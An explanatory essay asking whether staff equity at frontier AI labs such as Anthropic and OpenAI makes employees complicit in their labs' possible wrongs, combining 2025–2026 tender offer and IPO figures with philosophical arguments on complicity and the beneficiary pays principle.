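# Equity, benefit and complicity: does owning shares in an AI lab implicate its staff?

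## What do AI lab staff own, and what are they accused of?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Like most technology firms, they pay staff partly in salary and partly in equity: shares, options or similar units whose value follows that of the company. They differ from most technology firms in how many people, inside and outside the companies, think the product could do enormous harm, for instance by escaping human control or helping someone make a weapon. That danger falls on people who never agreed to it. In July 2026, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development because they feared it would outpace human oversight, according to a headline listed with 李's *IPO前再套现*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's share sales.

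For years, staff equity was mostly paper wealth. Then in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic arranged sales in which staff turned billions of dollars of it into cash. In November 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, which by one estimate made nearly all of its employees millionaires. This raises the question of whether people who grow rich from a risk to everyone share the blame for it. That question can involve several different accusations. Only some of them depend on whether the labs are doing wrong, but all of them depend on what an employee owns, when the employee can sell it, and what the employee loses by leaving.

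### From grant to cash

Equity pay begins with a grant, in which the company promises an employee a number of shares or rights to shares. The employee does not own them until they vest, which commonly takes four years at technology companies. Nothing vests until the end of the first year, when the employee receives a quarter of the grant. The rest vests monthly over the next three years. Someone who leaves early loses whatever has not vested.

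Different kinds of award can vest. An option is a right to buy a share at an exercise price, which the company fixes on the day of the grant. If the share's value rises above that price, the holder can buy it and gain the difference, but if the value falls below it, there is nothing to gain by exercising the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share when the unit vests, without the holder having to buy it. For years OpenAI used profit participation units, which were contractual claims on a slice of the future profits of its for-profit arm, not shares. It moved to ordinary stock when it reorganised in October 2025. The practical difference for staff was smaller than it may seem, because the units, like shares in any unlisted company, turned into cash mainly when the company arranged a sale.

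A tender offer is such a sale. Investors, or the company itself, offer to buy shares from staff at a set price, and the company decides who may take part and how much each person may sell. Companies do this partly to retain staff. Wilson (2026) explains in *AI liquidity* that staff of a firm that stays private for a long time may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it to pay the tax, and that they come to resent having wealth they can't use. The other way for staff to sell is through a listing, or initial public offering, after which anyone can buy and sell the shares on an exchange. Even then, a lockup usually bars staff from selling most of their shares for some months, so that too many sales at once don't drive down the price.

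A hypothetical engineer joins Anthropic on 1 February 2024 and receives 100,000 options with an exercise price of $2.91 each. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported from the company's filings that this was the average exercise price of the options its staff held when it listed. The grant, vesting dates and tender terms in this example are made up, but the exercise price, market prices and lockup rules are Anthropic's. After a year 25,000 options vest, and about 2,083 more vest each month after that.

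In February 2026, when the engineer has 50,000 vested options, Anthropic holds a tender offer. Suppose that the price is $20 a share and that each employee may sell a fifth of their vested options. The engineer exercises 10,000 options for $29,100, sells the shares for $200,000, and keeps $170,900 before tax.

Nine months later Anthropic lists at $83 a share. By now 68,750 options have vested, of which the engineer still has 58,750. After subtracting the exercise price of $2.91 each, they are worth about $4.7 million. On the first day of trading the engineer may sell a tenth of them, 5,875 shares, and at that day's closing price of $97.17 makes about $554,000 before tax. The engineer can't yet sell the other 52,875, which lose roughly $500,000 in value when the price falls to $87.64 two trading days later. A further 35% of the holding can be sold after Anthropic publishes its results for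 2026, and the rest by the middle of May 2027 at the latest. The 31,250 options that have not vested are worth about $2.6 million at $87.64, but the engineer gets all of them only by staying until February 2028.

The engineer's incentives depend on which stage the money has reached. The cash from the tender offer belongs to the engineer whatever happens next. The locked shares give the engineer a reason to care about the share price, even after quitting. The unvested options give the engineer a reason to stay.

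Selling early also has a cost. The 10,000 shares that sold for $200,000 in February would have been worth $830,000 at the listing price. Anthropic's employee share sale in early 2026 came in below the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been ready to spend, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. One likely reason is that some staff expected to make more by waiting for the listing.

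### How much money there is

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated that this was about $107,000 per employee per month, or close to $1.3 million a year. Most engineering salaries in the industry are in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, so equity probably makes up half or more of a package that size.

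The split between salary and equity can change after the grant, though, because the equity's value moves with the share price while the salary is fixed. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion a little over a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The share price rose by a smaller factor because the company issued new shares during that time. But if someone's pay was half salary and half equity, and the share price rose only tenfold, equity would make up ten elevenths of what they earned for that year's work. An employee who joined for a comfortable salary and some stock can therefore end up with nearly all their wealth in stock without making any new decision.

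OpenAI has held the most tender offers. By June 2026 it had completed at least eight share sales in five years, which brought its staff more than $9 billion, according to figures Wilson cited. The largest, in October 2025, came to $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI held another sale of about $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, 金融界 reported. Current and former staff could both sell, and OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of bringing in outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, as it had before. Together, these sales come to more than $16 billion.

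Anthropic, a younger company, ran its first buyback later, in May 2025, after a funding round that valued it at $58 billion before the new money (Nolan's $61.5 billion includes it). In February 2026 it was preparing a second sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Employees who kept their shares over those nine months saw the company's valuation rise about sixfold.

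Anthropic listed on 18 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each and raising a record $81.3 billion. The price valued the whole company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts the shares that staff options and similar promises will become. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported that most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the seven co-founders up to 365, with earlier release possible after certain quarterly results. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the results for 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) reported that up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors and officers became eligible for sale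 that first day, though nobody outside yet knows how many were sold.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. Staff held some 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other equity awards, which Fore valued at $232 billion at the listing price. That is around 15% of the company, or roughly $44 million per employee. The average is misleading because a few hundred early hires hold much of the equity. Cameron cited an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and about 600 held more than $100 million, while Fore put the second group at 400 or more. If all 2,800 still work there, the median employee has about $10 million. These figures are rough, because they are modelled from a filing and the share price has moved by more than $10 in a day. Even so, a typical employee's equity is clearly worth many years of salary.

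OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a public listing. The company confidentially filed draft listing papers in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out listing that year. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks about a private funding round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. Until OpenAI lists, its employees depend mainly on the company for chances to sell their shares.

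Google DeepMind staff hold their equity as stock in Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Once it has vested, they can sell it on the open market without a tender offer, subject to the usual rules on insider trading. The stock's price also depends on search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing, so one model's success or failure affects a DeepMind researcher's wealth far less than it would an Anthropic researcher's. Google also owns about 14% of Anthropic, a holding worth roughly $135 billion in June 2026 by Nolan's account, so a DeepMind researcher with Alphabet stock indirectly owns a small part of a competitor.

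### What complicity is, and what it is not

Complicity is responsibility for one's part in a wrong that others carry out. The textbook example is a getaway driver, who is to blame for a robbery even though others carry it out. In this case, someone else commits a wrong, and the accomplice has some connection to it and knows, or ought to know, what is going on. Philosophers disagree about which connections are enough to make someone complicit. Helping with a wrong clearly can be enough, but it is much less clear whether merely benefiting from one can be, and much of the argument about AI equity depends on that question.

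Complicity is easily confused with other things that resemble it. Suppose that a chemical works knowingly poisons a river. The driver who hauls the waste to the riverbank contributes to the wrong, and would contribute just as much if he were unpaid. A woman in another city, who inherited shares in the works and lives on the dividends, benefits from the wrong but did nothing to cause it. Her grandson grows up in the house that the dividends bought, learns where the money came from, and feels stained by it. If he is right, he suffers from moral taint, which comes from being connected with a wrong through no fault of one's own.

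The chemist who certifies the river water and owns shares in the works has a conflict of interest, because a secondary interest, his money, could unduly influence a judgment that other people trust him to make. The conflict begins the day he buys the shares, before he has tested anything, and it remains even if the water turns out to be clean and his certificate is correct.

Several accusations can apply to the same lab employee at once, which is probably why people confuse them. Someone who trains models contributes to whatever the lab does. The same person gains from it through equity, may feel uneasy about the gain, and may also have the job of judging whether a model is safe to release. Only the gain comes from the equity by definition. The employee's training work would contribute just as much if they were paid only a salary.

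Anthropic's share structure also separates influence from money. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document filed before listing in the United States, describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock carries votes on certain limited matters but no economic rights. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI who is critical of the labs, concluded from a close reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the board. If that is right, an employee who gave away all their ordinary stock would keep a small share of control, and with it perhaps some responsibility for how the company uses its power.

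### Four charges

Put as plainly as possible, the accusations against staff who hold equity are these:

1. They share in a wrong that their lab commits, because they gain from it.
2. The money stains them, whether or not they are at fault.
3. The money distorts their judgment, so that they think the danger smaller, or their employer more careful, than they otherwise would.
4. The money keeps them quiet about dangers that they do see.

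The first two charges hold only if the lab's conduct is wrong. Otherwise, a fortune made at a lab is morally like one made at any other successful company. Many staff deny that there is a wrong. A common defence is that somebody will build very powerful AI in any case, and that the world is safer with careful people at the front. Anthropic's filing commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and as a public benefit corporation it has a legal duty to weigh that purpose against its stockholders' financial interests. Mowshowitz thinks the same filing plays down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, while resting its business plan on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. Knowing who owns shares doesn't settle this dispute, so the two charges have to be conditional: if a lab acts wrongly, its shareholding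 staff are complicit or tainted. Whether the condition is met may vary from lab to lab.

The charges of distorted judgment and of silence don't depend on that condition. An employee with $4.7 million in locked shares might look at a lab's test results and correctly conclude that its models are safe enough to release. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the employee would have reached the same conclusion if the tests had come out badly. Anthropic seems to accept that money can sway people who judge the company, since it wants the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust to be "financially disinterested". As Fore noted, it has also reportedly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, though Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on private coaching to get through the interviews.

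The charge of distorted judgment also bears on the first two. Staff know more than almost anyone about what goes on inside a lab, so their denial that the lab does wrong should carry weight. It carries less if equity distorts their judgment, though they may still be right, as people with a stake in a conclusion often are.

Silence can do harm even at a well-run lab, because a regulator who never hears about a minor fault cannot ask for a repair. The terms of vesting and sale can give staff a strong financial reason to stay silent. The invented engineer would lose about $2.6 million in unvested options by resigning in protest, and a public warning that pushed down the share price would reduce the value of the locked holdings of the engineer and every colleague. At an unlisted company, the employer also decides who may sell in a tender offer. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put even vested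 equity at risk for leavers who would not promise not to criticise the company. After a listing, employees with freely tradable shares can sell them without asking anyone, but staff who leave DeepMind still forfeit their unvested equity, as they do at Anthropic.

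## Does benefiting from a wrong make someone complicit in it?

Anyone who says that lab staff share in a wrong because they gain from it is treating gain as a way of taking part. Two leading modern books on complicity give that idea little support. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz ties complicity to intention. He argues that people answer for what a group does if they meant to do their part in it, even if their part made no difference. His central example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin instead tie complicity to causal contribution, so that an accomplice is someone who knowingly does something that helps, or at least could have helped, another person do wrong. In their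 view, an accomplice who also shares the wrongdoer's purpose is more to blame, but complicity doesn't require a shared purpose.

The hypothetical engineer's equity is hard to judge apart from the work, so it is easier to start with someone who benefits without doing the work. Suppose the engineer has a sister who has never worked in technology, and surprises her with a gift of 1,000 Anthropic shares. At $87.64 each, they are worth $87,640. Suppose also, purely for argument, that the company has wronged and hurt some people, and that the wrong made the shares more valuable. The sister didn't intend any of this or help it happen, so she is not an accomplice on either book's account. If she shares the blame anyway, it can only be because she benefited.

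### Helping the thief and holding the loot

An older list of accomplices seems to leave room for people who benefit from a wrong. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, asked who besides a thief must make good the victim's loss. His answer, published in English by the Christian Classics Ethereal Library as *Whether restitution is binding on those who have not taken?*, gives nine ways to become liable: ordering the theft, advising it, consenting to it, praising the thief, receiving, taking part, staying silent, failing to prevent the theft and failing to report it.

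Aquinas lists nine ways a person can cause an unjust taking, either directly or by failing to stop one that they had a duty to stop. Two of these are "receiving" and "taking part", and both require more than having the goods. His receiver is a "receiver of thieves", who shelters the thief and gives other help. His participant joins in the theft as well as sharing the booty. Someone who merely ends up with some of the money does not cause the taking.

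Aquinas mentions pay once, when he writes that officials who neglect their duty and let thieves prosper must repay the victims, because they are paid to keep justice. The salary matters because of the job it pays for. By that reasoning, a safety tester at a lab who ignored a failed test could be liable, while a cook there with the same number of shares would not be.

Having the stolen goods affects who ultimately pays. In Aquinas's order of payment, the person who commanded the theft owes the victim first, then the person who carried it out, then the others. Once one of them has paid, the rest owe the victim nothing more, but the main culprits who took the goods must reimburse whoever paid. People also have a separate duty to return property that belongs to others. According to a digest of the same part of Aquinas by the Catholic Treasury Network, keeping such property is sinful, just as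 taking it is.

English law drew a similar line between helping a wrongdoer and holding the benefits of the wrong. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that anyone who knows of a felony and then receives or assists the felon is an accessory after the fact. In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry (2014) read this as a way of taking part in the crime, but set it aside to ask what, if anything, is wrong with benefiting by itself.

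A dealer who knowingly buys stolen phones is at fault because he keeps the phones from their owners and gives thieves a reason to steal more. He would be just as guilty if he resold the phones at a loss, so his fault doesn't depend on profit. The sister does neither of these things. Nobody else has a claim to her shares, and the lab's managers don't know she has them, so they take no extra risks because of her.

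### A debt without blame

She may still owe something under the beneficiary pays principle, which holds that people who gain from a wrong, even innocently, owe something to its victims because they gained. Philosophers often trace the principle to *Preferential Hiring* (1973), in which Judith Jarvis Thomson defended favouring women and Black applicants for jobs as a way of making amends for discrimination. Thomson conceded that few of the young white men who lost out had wronged anyone themselves. But she replied that "they have profited from the wrongs the community did" (quoted in Daniel Butt, *On Benefiting from Injustice*, 2007), so it was not entirely inappropriate for them to bear the burden.

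Butt's own argument begins with an imagined case in which A, B, C and D each farm a quarter of a remote island. Only one crop grows there, and each person needs 200 kilos of it a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and harvests 700 kilos, while the others work five hours a day and harvest 200 each. Then D secretly diverts the underground river, intending to take B's and C's water, but gets the engineering wrong and sends the water to B instead. At the next harvest A has 700 kilos as usual, B has 400, and C and D have nothing. D dies by suicide and so can't repay anyone, and C will starve unless someone gives C 200 kilos.

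Both A and B could do it. A would have 500 kilos left and B would have 200. Butt applies a theory of the political philosopher David Miller, who gives four grounds for saying that a particular person should put a bad situation right: they caused it, are morally responsible for it, are able to fix it, or belong to the same community as the sufferer. Neither A nor B caused C's loss or deserves blame for it, and the islanders have no communal ties. That leaves ability, which points to A. Butt thinks this is the wrong answer, because A worked for the surplus, whereas B's extra 200 kilos came from the same act that ruined C. If B hands them over, B and C each have what they would have had if D had left the river alone.

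Butt bases this judgment on consistency, arguing that people undermine their condemnation of D's act if they refuse to reverse its effects because those effects are profitable.

Robert Fullinwider had already objected to the principle with an example. While a homeowner is on holiday, a neighbour pays builders to repair the neighbour's own drive, but an enemy of the neighbour swaps the instructions and the builders repair the homeowner's drive instead. Fullinwider thought that the homeowner would be generous to pay for the work but has no duty to. Butt answers that the example seems convincing only because it offers a choice between paying everything and paying nothing. If the work cost £500, and the homeowner would have refused it at that price but gladly paid £200, then paying £500 would leave the homeowner £300 worse off than if the enemy had done nothing, which would create a second victim.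 Butt therefore sets the limit at £200, which would leave the homeowner no worse off.

People can honestly disagree about what a driveway is worth to them, but the value of money is harder to dispute. Shares in an unlisted company are in between, because an employee could say that the official price means little while the shares can't be sold. Once the shares trade on the Nasdaq, employees mostly lose that excuse, at least for shares outside a lockup, and the sister can sell hers for $87,640 within a day.

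She would owe a debt, and a debtor need not have done anything wrong. B is innocent on the day of the harvest. If B then keeps the 400 kilos while C starves, and nobody else is likely to help, B does wrong by withholding the food, not by having received it. Butt's later paper, *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014), develops this into a modified principle that people can deserve blame for failing to give up an involuntary gain as compensation. He tests it on a case in which an enemy's trick, like the one with the driveway, leads a gardener to cut a homeowner's hedge into a peacock by mistake, and the neighbour loses £1,000. The homeowner had meant to order the same peacock for the same price but forgot to post the letter, and is standing at the door with the cash in an envelope when the neighbour explains what happened. Butt reports that audiences divide sharply over whether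 the homeowner must hand over the money, even though these details favour his principle.

The same paper comes closest to deriving complicity from benefit. Butt describes an intuition that a person who won't give up such a gain is "complicitous" in the wrong, or at least not sufficiently opposed to it. The weaker version is easier to accept, because the enemy had finished swapping the notes before the homeowner came back from holiday, so keeping the envelope shut can't have contributed to the swap. Keeping it shut is a new wrong against the neighbour, and the homeowner alone is responsible for it.

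Goodin and Barry suggest that someone who may have gained from a wrong could give up a share of the gain equal to the probability that it came from one. This matters here because people dispute whether the labs do wrong at all. A man going through his dead father's papers finds hints, but no proof, that his father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. If the education was worth $100,000 to him and he thinks there is a 30% chance that a bribe got him in, he could give up $30,000. An engineer who saw a 30% chance that the lab was acting wrongly might likewise give up $51,270 of the $170,900 from the tender offer. That stretches the rule, though, because the son knows that bribery is wrong and doubts only whether it happened, while much of the argument about the labs is over whether the things they openly do are wrong.

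### When keeping a gain keeps the harm going

In Butt's cases, the victim's loss leads directly to the beneficiary's gain. When the connection is less direct, it is less plausible that the beneficiary owes the victim anything for it. Barry and Wiens, in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm* (2016), imagine a terrorist's bomb that drives a man into a café, where he meets his future business partner, and the two grow rich together. They would never have met without the bomb, yet it seems far-fetched that they owe the wounded more than other rich people do.

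Barry and Wiens conclude that gaining from a wrong is never enough by itself to give someone a special duty to the victims. They argue that an innocent beneficiary has this duty if and only if taking and keeping the gain sustains the wrongful harm. A beneficiary can sustain the harm either by holding something the victim has a claim to, or by gaining from a practice that breaches the victim's claims.

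The simplest example of holding is a stolen car. Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan and vanishes. As long as she keeps the car, John goes without it, so she must give it back. John can also have a claim if Bill keeps the stolen car and gives Susan his old one. The theft made Bill richer by the value of John's car, so John can claim up to that amount from what Bill passed on to her. But the claim fails if Bill gave Susan the old car to pay a debt, because she already had a right to it, and it ends if Bill later compensates John in full. If John has to replace his car and happens to buy Susan's own car, she profits from the theft without holding anything of his.

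A vested share seldom fits this pattern. Its value is mostly what investors expect the company to earn, and the people a dangerous model might hurt never had a claim to those earnings. It could fit if the lab had built its models with stolen goods, such as a rival's trade secrets. The lab's wealth would then include something the rival has a claim to, like J. But the engineer received the shares as pay for work already done and so, unless the engineer knew of the theft, is like Susan in the case where Bill owed her money. The sister gave nothing for her shares, so the rival could more easily pursue her if it couldn't recover its loss from the lab. It would be strange to call her more complicit than the engineer, because a duty to return property depends on who has a right to it, and the person with the weaker right may have had less to do with the wrong.

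As an example of gaining from a practice, Barry and Wiens describe a law firm whose senior members make it harder for women to win promotion. The women have a claim to fair treatment, but no particular woman has a claim to a particular post, so a man who gets one isn't holding her property. He still owes the women something if the practice directly gave him an advantage, that advantage got him the post, and it contravened their claim to fair treatment. He owes it until that claim is resolved.

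Equity comes closer to this example. Suppose people have a claim on a lab to test, before it releases a model, whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Managers skip the tests, release the model three months early and win customers, and the share price rises by $10. Somebody then uses the model to hurt people. The sister's 1,000 shares have gained $10,000 through an advantage the managers got by breaching the victims' claim. Barry and Wiens treat buyers of sweatshop clothes similarly. The clothes are cheap because the workers' claims to decent pay and conditions go unmet, so even buyers who know nothing about it owe the workers something.

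The sister's gain may still count under Barry and Wiens's requirement that a practice benefit someone directly, even though skipping the tests helped the lab directly and her only through her shares. Cheap labour also benefits the buyer of a shirt through a manufacturer and a shop, so they can't mean "directly" very strictly.

An employee who owns shares also could not excuse her gains by replying that the shares would have risen anyway. Barry and Wiens argue that if a third party's bribe wins a firm a government contract, the losing bidders still have a complaint even if the firm would have won without the bribe, and the firm must at least accept a new round of bidding. A beneficiary can meet her duty by compensating the victims or by working to reform the practice that wronged them. On this view, the OpenAI and Anthropic staff who asked the United States in July 2026 to control the pace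 of AI development might have been meeting part of this duty, even if they kept all their shares.

The debt also ends when someone else settles it. If the women sue the law firm and win full compensation and proper reforms, the men owe them nothing further for their promotions. Goodin and Barry are stricter. In one of their cases, ten students get into Harvard through bribes and only one other applicant loses a place. A tenth of each student's gain might be enough to compensate that applicant, but Goodin and Barry think each student should give up their whole gain. At a lab with thousands of shareholders, a great deal of money could depend on which view is right.

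### Why the beneficiary and not somebody else?

Some critics of the principle also feel that B should be the one to help C, but doubt that this is because B benefited from a wrong. Knight (2013), in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck*, points out that B and C also differ in brute luck, meaning the results of risks they did not deliberately take. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through brute luck, so they too would want B to help C.

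To distinguish the two explanations, Knight adds two characters. Bystander is exactly as well off as the beneficiary, but through natural talent. Unfortunate is exactly as badly off as the victim, but through natural bad luck. Under the beneficiary principle, Bystander has no duty to help and Unfortunate has no claim to be helped. If the beneficiary has $10,000 a year to give up, and the victim and Unfortunate each live on $10,000, the principle directs all of the money to the victim, who ends up with $20,000 while Unfortunate still has $10,000. Knight thinks $15,000 each would be fairer.

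If he is right, the sister owes the badly off in general whatever any equally lucky person owes them. It would make no difference whether her shares rose because of a wrong or a fair and popular product. His view is harder to apply to staff, because taking pay in shares is a deliberate gamble, and luck egalitarians usually object less to inequalities that come from gambles people chose. Fornaroli also argues in *On corrective and distributive requirements* that one can defend the principle only as a matter of distributive justice, which concerns who should have how much, rather than as a way of righting wrongs.

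Barry and Wiens reply that luck can't explain why Susan owes John in particular. If luck created a duty to help, the partners from the café would have one too, since they were as lucky as anyone. This is a good reply for a stolen car, where one person's gain matches another's loss. It would be weaker if an AI model harmed thousands of people while thousands of others owned shares in its developer.

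Lindstad (2019), in *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?*, tests three defences of the principle on a case in which a driver deliberately runs over the leading candidate for a job. He does it so that his friend Peter, who knows nothing of the plan, will get the job. Lindstad is inclined to think that Peter has a special reason to help the victim, but finds that none of the three defences explains why.

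Butt argues from consistency that condemning a wrong commits people to repairing its effects. But that would commit everyone who condemns it, and a wealthy stranger could help with less sacrifice than Peter. Butt might answer that Peter in particular should bring the world closer to how it would have been without the crash. Lindstad replies that, by the same logic, a woman whose father raped her mother could not condemn the rape without wishing away her own existence. Butt's 2007 paper offers the partial answer that people can give back resources but not their having been born. That limits what he would ask of Peter, but it doesn't explain why the causal link should matter so much.

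Lindstad argues, against Barry and Wiens, that keeping a gain from a wrong rarely sustains the wrong. In one of Barry and Wiens's own examples, a thief takes Wanda's car, she misses a job interview, and Brent, the only other candidate, gets the job. If Brent could persuade the employer to interview again, he prolongs the obstruction of Wanda by not doing so. But if the company has since frozen hiring, his resignation would not give her back her chance at the job. He could still give her money, but so could anyone else with money to spare.

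This objection seriously weakens the case against shareholders. If the sister gives her 1,000 shares to a museum, the lab's managers can keep skipping tests, and the people the model hurt are no better off. An employee who could get the tests run is more like Brent at the time when the employer is still willing to interview. But that power comes with the job, whether or not the employee owns shares.

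The philosopher Tom Parr offers the third defence. He holds that it is bad for immoral plans to succeed, so their intended beneficiaries have an extra reason to give up what they got. Lindstad answers that the wish to benefit someone is usually the innocent part of the plan. A man who robs a bank to help a sick child does wrong by robbing the bank, not by wanting to help the child.

Even if the sister ought to give up the gain, someone has to explain why it should go to the victims of that particular wrong. *Benefiting from injustice and the common-source problem* (Duus-Otterström 2016) illustrates the problem with an example. Ada steals $100 from Bob, gives it to Clare and disappears. A different thief steals $100 from David. Bob and David are equally badly off, so critics of the principle say that Clare could just as well toss a coin or give them $50 each.

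Duus-Otterström offers two reasons to favour Bob. First, Ada may have wanted to enrich Clare at Bob's expense, and paying David would still leave Bob worse off, as she intended. Second, even without such a plan, the money should go where it would have been if the wrong had not happened. He calls this weak restitution, because the victim need not have owned the thing. In a case he borrows, a bribe takes a job from Adam and gives it to Sam, whose next-best job would have paid 20% less. The extra pay was never Adam's property, but he would have earned it without the bribe. Duus-Otterström allows that such reasons may be weak, perhaps only strong enough to break a tie, and that Sam might still do better to give the money to Oxfam.

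Neither reason easily links a shareholder to the people a lab has hurt. Managers who skip tests want to get ahead of other labs, and injuring people is not part of their plan. If the managers had run the tests, the victims would have kept their health, but they would not have had the sister's extra $10,000. That money would more likely have gone to a slower, more careful rival that lost customers to the early release. If skipping the tests also wronged the rival, weak restitution would give the sister a reason to pay the rival's shareholders, but critics of AI fortunes are unlikely to have that in mind.

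### If the lab cannot pay

While a lab is rich, the people it has wronged can claim compensation from it, and its shareholders bear the cost through a lower share price. Butt would have beneficiaries compensate victims mainly when the wrongdoer can't or won't. A lab might be unable to pay if it caused harm that exceeded its whole value. It would go bankrupt and its shares would become worthless, so anyone who still held them would have no gain left to give up. But the engineer would still have the $170,900 from the tender offer, and the sister would have her $87,640 if she had sold in time, while injured people went without compensation.

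This is where the argument from benefit is strongest. If half of the sister's sale price came from the wrong, she could owe the injured up to $43,820 on Butt's principle, since paying it would leave her no worse off than if the lab had behaved well. If she had innocently spent the money, Barry and Wiens would reduce the debt but probably not cancel it. She could also point out that the cash came from a stranger who bought her shares, lost everything, and may want it back too. If she accepted that she owed the money and kept it anyway, she would deserve blame for keeping it, but that would not retroactively make her one of the people who released the model.

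So passive benefit can create a debt, and refusing to pay that debt can be wrong, but the benefit does not give anyone a share in the original wrong. Even the debt requires victims, and a lab that has so far only taken risks may have none. It also matters that the engineer accepted the shares as pay for helping to build the models, while the sister neither asked for them nor did anything to earn them. Barry and Wiens write only about innocent beneficiaries, and their standard for innocence is demanding. Someone who even suspects that a gift has a bad origin can't later defend keeping it by saying they had made plans around it.

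## What does equity add for someone who already does the work?

The sister can say she did nothing to get her shares, but the engineer applied for the job, spent two years training models and signed a contract that included the options. If the lab acts wrongly and the engineer knows it, that work is enough for complicity on Kutz's account and on Lepora and Goodin's, however the lab paid for it. This leaves open whether taking the shares is a further wrong, increases what the engineer owes, or is just a more lucrative form of pay.

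### Gains that people choose

In *Voluntary Benefits from Wrongdoing* (2014), the philosopher Avia Pasternak accepts the beneficiary pays principle, on which an innocent person who gains from wrongdoing can owe up to the amount they gained. But she argues that a voluntary beneficiary, someone who could have refused the gain and took it, can owe more. Her example, as Unterreiner describes it in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, is a company that lowers its costs and raises its profits by knowingly signing a contract with an overseas factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. If the factory can't pay all the compensation its workers are due, Pasternak thinks it reasonable to make the company pay them more than it earned from the deal.

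Her reason is that people have a duty to victims "not to benefit from the wrong done to them". The company breaks this duty by accepting the gain, whatever the factory's bosses have done. The beneficiary pays principle contains no such duty, and Unterreiner illustrates the difference with an example. A regime wipes out an entire ethnic group, melts its belongings into gold ingots and gives them to another group. Nobody is left to compensate, yet it would still seem wrong for the new owners to spend the gold on a swimming pool.

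Skipping safety tests raised the share price by $10, which brought the sister $10,000. The same rise would have brought the engineer $587,500 on 58,750 vested options. On Pasternak's view, the engineer could owe the victims more than $587,500, provided the engineer chose the gain knowing where it came from.

It isn't obvious when the engineer chose this gain. The company in Pasternak's example knew what it was buying, whereas the engineer signed in February 2024, before anyone had skipped a test. Exercising options is a fresh decision each time, so an engineer who learned about the skipped tests in the summer of 2026 could have left the remaining options unexercised. But only $10 of each share's $87.64 came from the skipped tests, and refusing the option would mean giving up more than seven times that amount in honest pay. It seems harsh to call a gain voluntary when refusing it costs that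 much. Pasternak could fairly answer that the engineer was free to exercise the options and hand over the $10 per share.

A lockup can make a gain unavoidable. If the managers skip more tests in January 2027 and the share price jumps, staff who can't sell their locked shares get richer. Philosophers usually presume that people in this position are innocent if they did nothing to help. Goodin and Pasternak (2016), in *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, reject that presumption for people who intend, in certain ways, to benefit from the wrong. They argue that forming such an intention and acting on it is itself wrong, even if the benefit would have come anyway. Jin (2015), in *Intention, benefits, and benefitting from injustice*, had already criticized earlier theories for leaving out the beneficiary's psychology, and sorted all cases of benefiting into three categories to correct this.

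Suppose two cooks at the lab hold equal numbers of locked shares, and both hear that the managers are about to skip the tests. One is appalled. The other puts down a deposit on a house, counting on the share price to jump. They gain the same amount, but if Goodin and Pasternak are right, the cook who put down the deposit has probably done something wrong and the appalled one hasn't. It is harder to see how the deposit could make that cook an accomplice, since the managers don't know about it and would have skipped the tests anyway. Kutz's account doesn't obviously make the cook an accomplice either, because hoping to profit from what a group does is different from intending to do one's part in it.

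### The campaigner who profits from cancer

In the 2005 film *Thank You for Smoking*, the tobacco lobbyist Nick Naylor appears on live television with an anti-smoking campaigner, Ron Goode, and a fifteen-year-old boy with cancer. Naylor accuses Goode of wanting the boy to die, because each death from smoking raises the budget of Goode's organisation. The accusation is absurd, but the claim about the budget could well be true. Unterreiner uses it to introduce a puzzle: the people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes those who most oppose it. For example, a newspaper that attacks an unjust president may win thousands of subscribers because he is in office.

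This is awkward for Pasternak's view. Goode could have worked for an insurance company, so he is a voluntary beneficiary. It would be strange to tell him to give up his salary, and stranger to charge him a penalty as well.

Unterreiner concludes that for this kind of wrongdoing, a beneficiary must both choose the gain and intend to use the injustice mainly as a means to their own benefit. Unterreiner imagines a second Goode who does the same work with the same results, but whose diary celebrates the rising number of teenage deaths because they will pay for his spring break in Cancún. The two men choose their jobs equally freely, but Unterreiner judges that the second has acted wrongly and owes something, while the first owes nothing.

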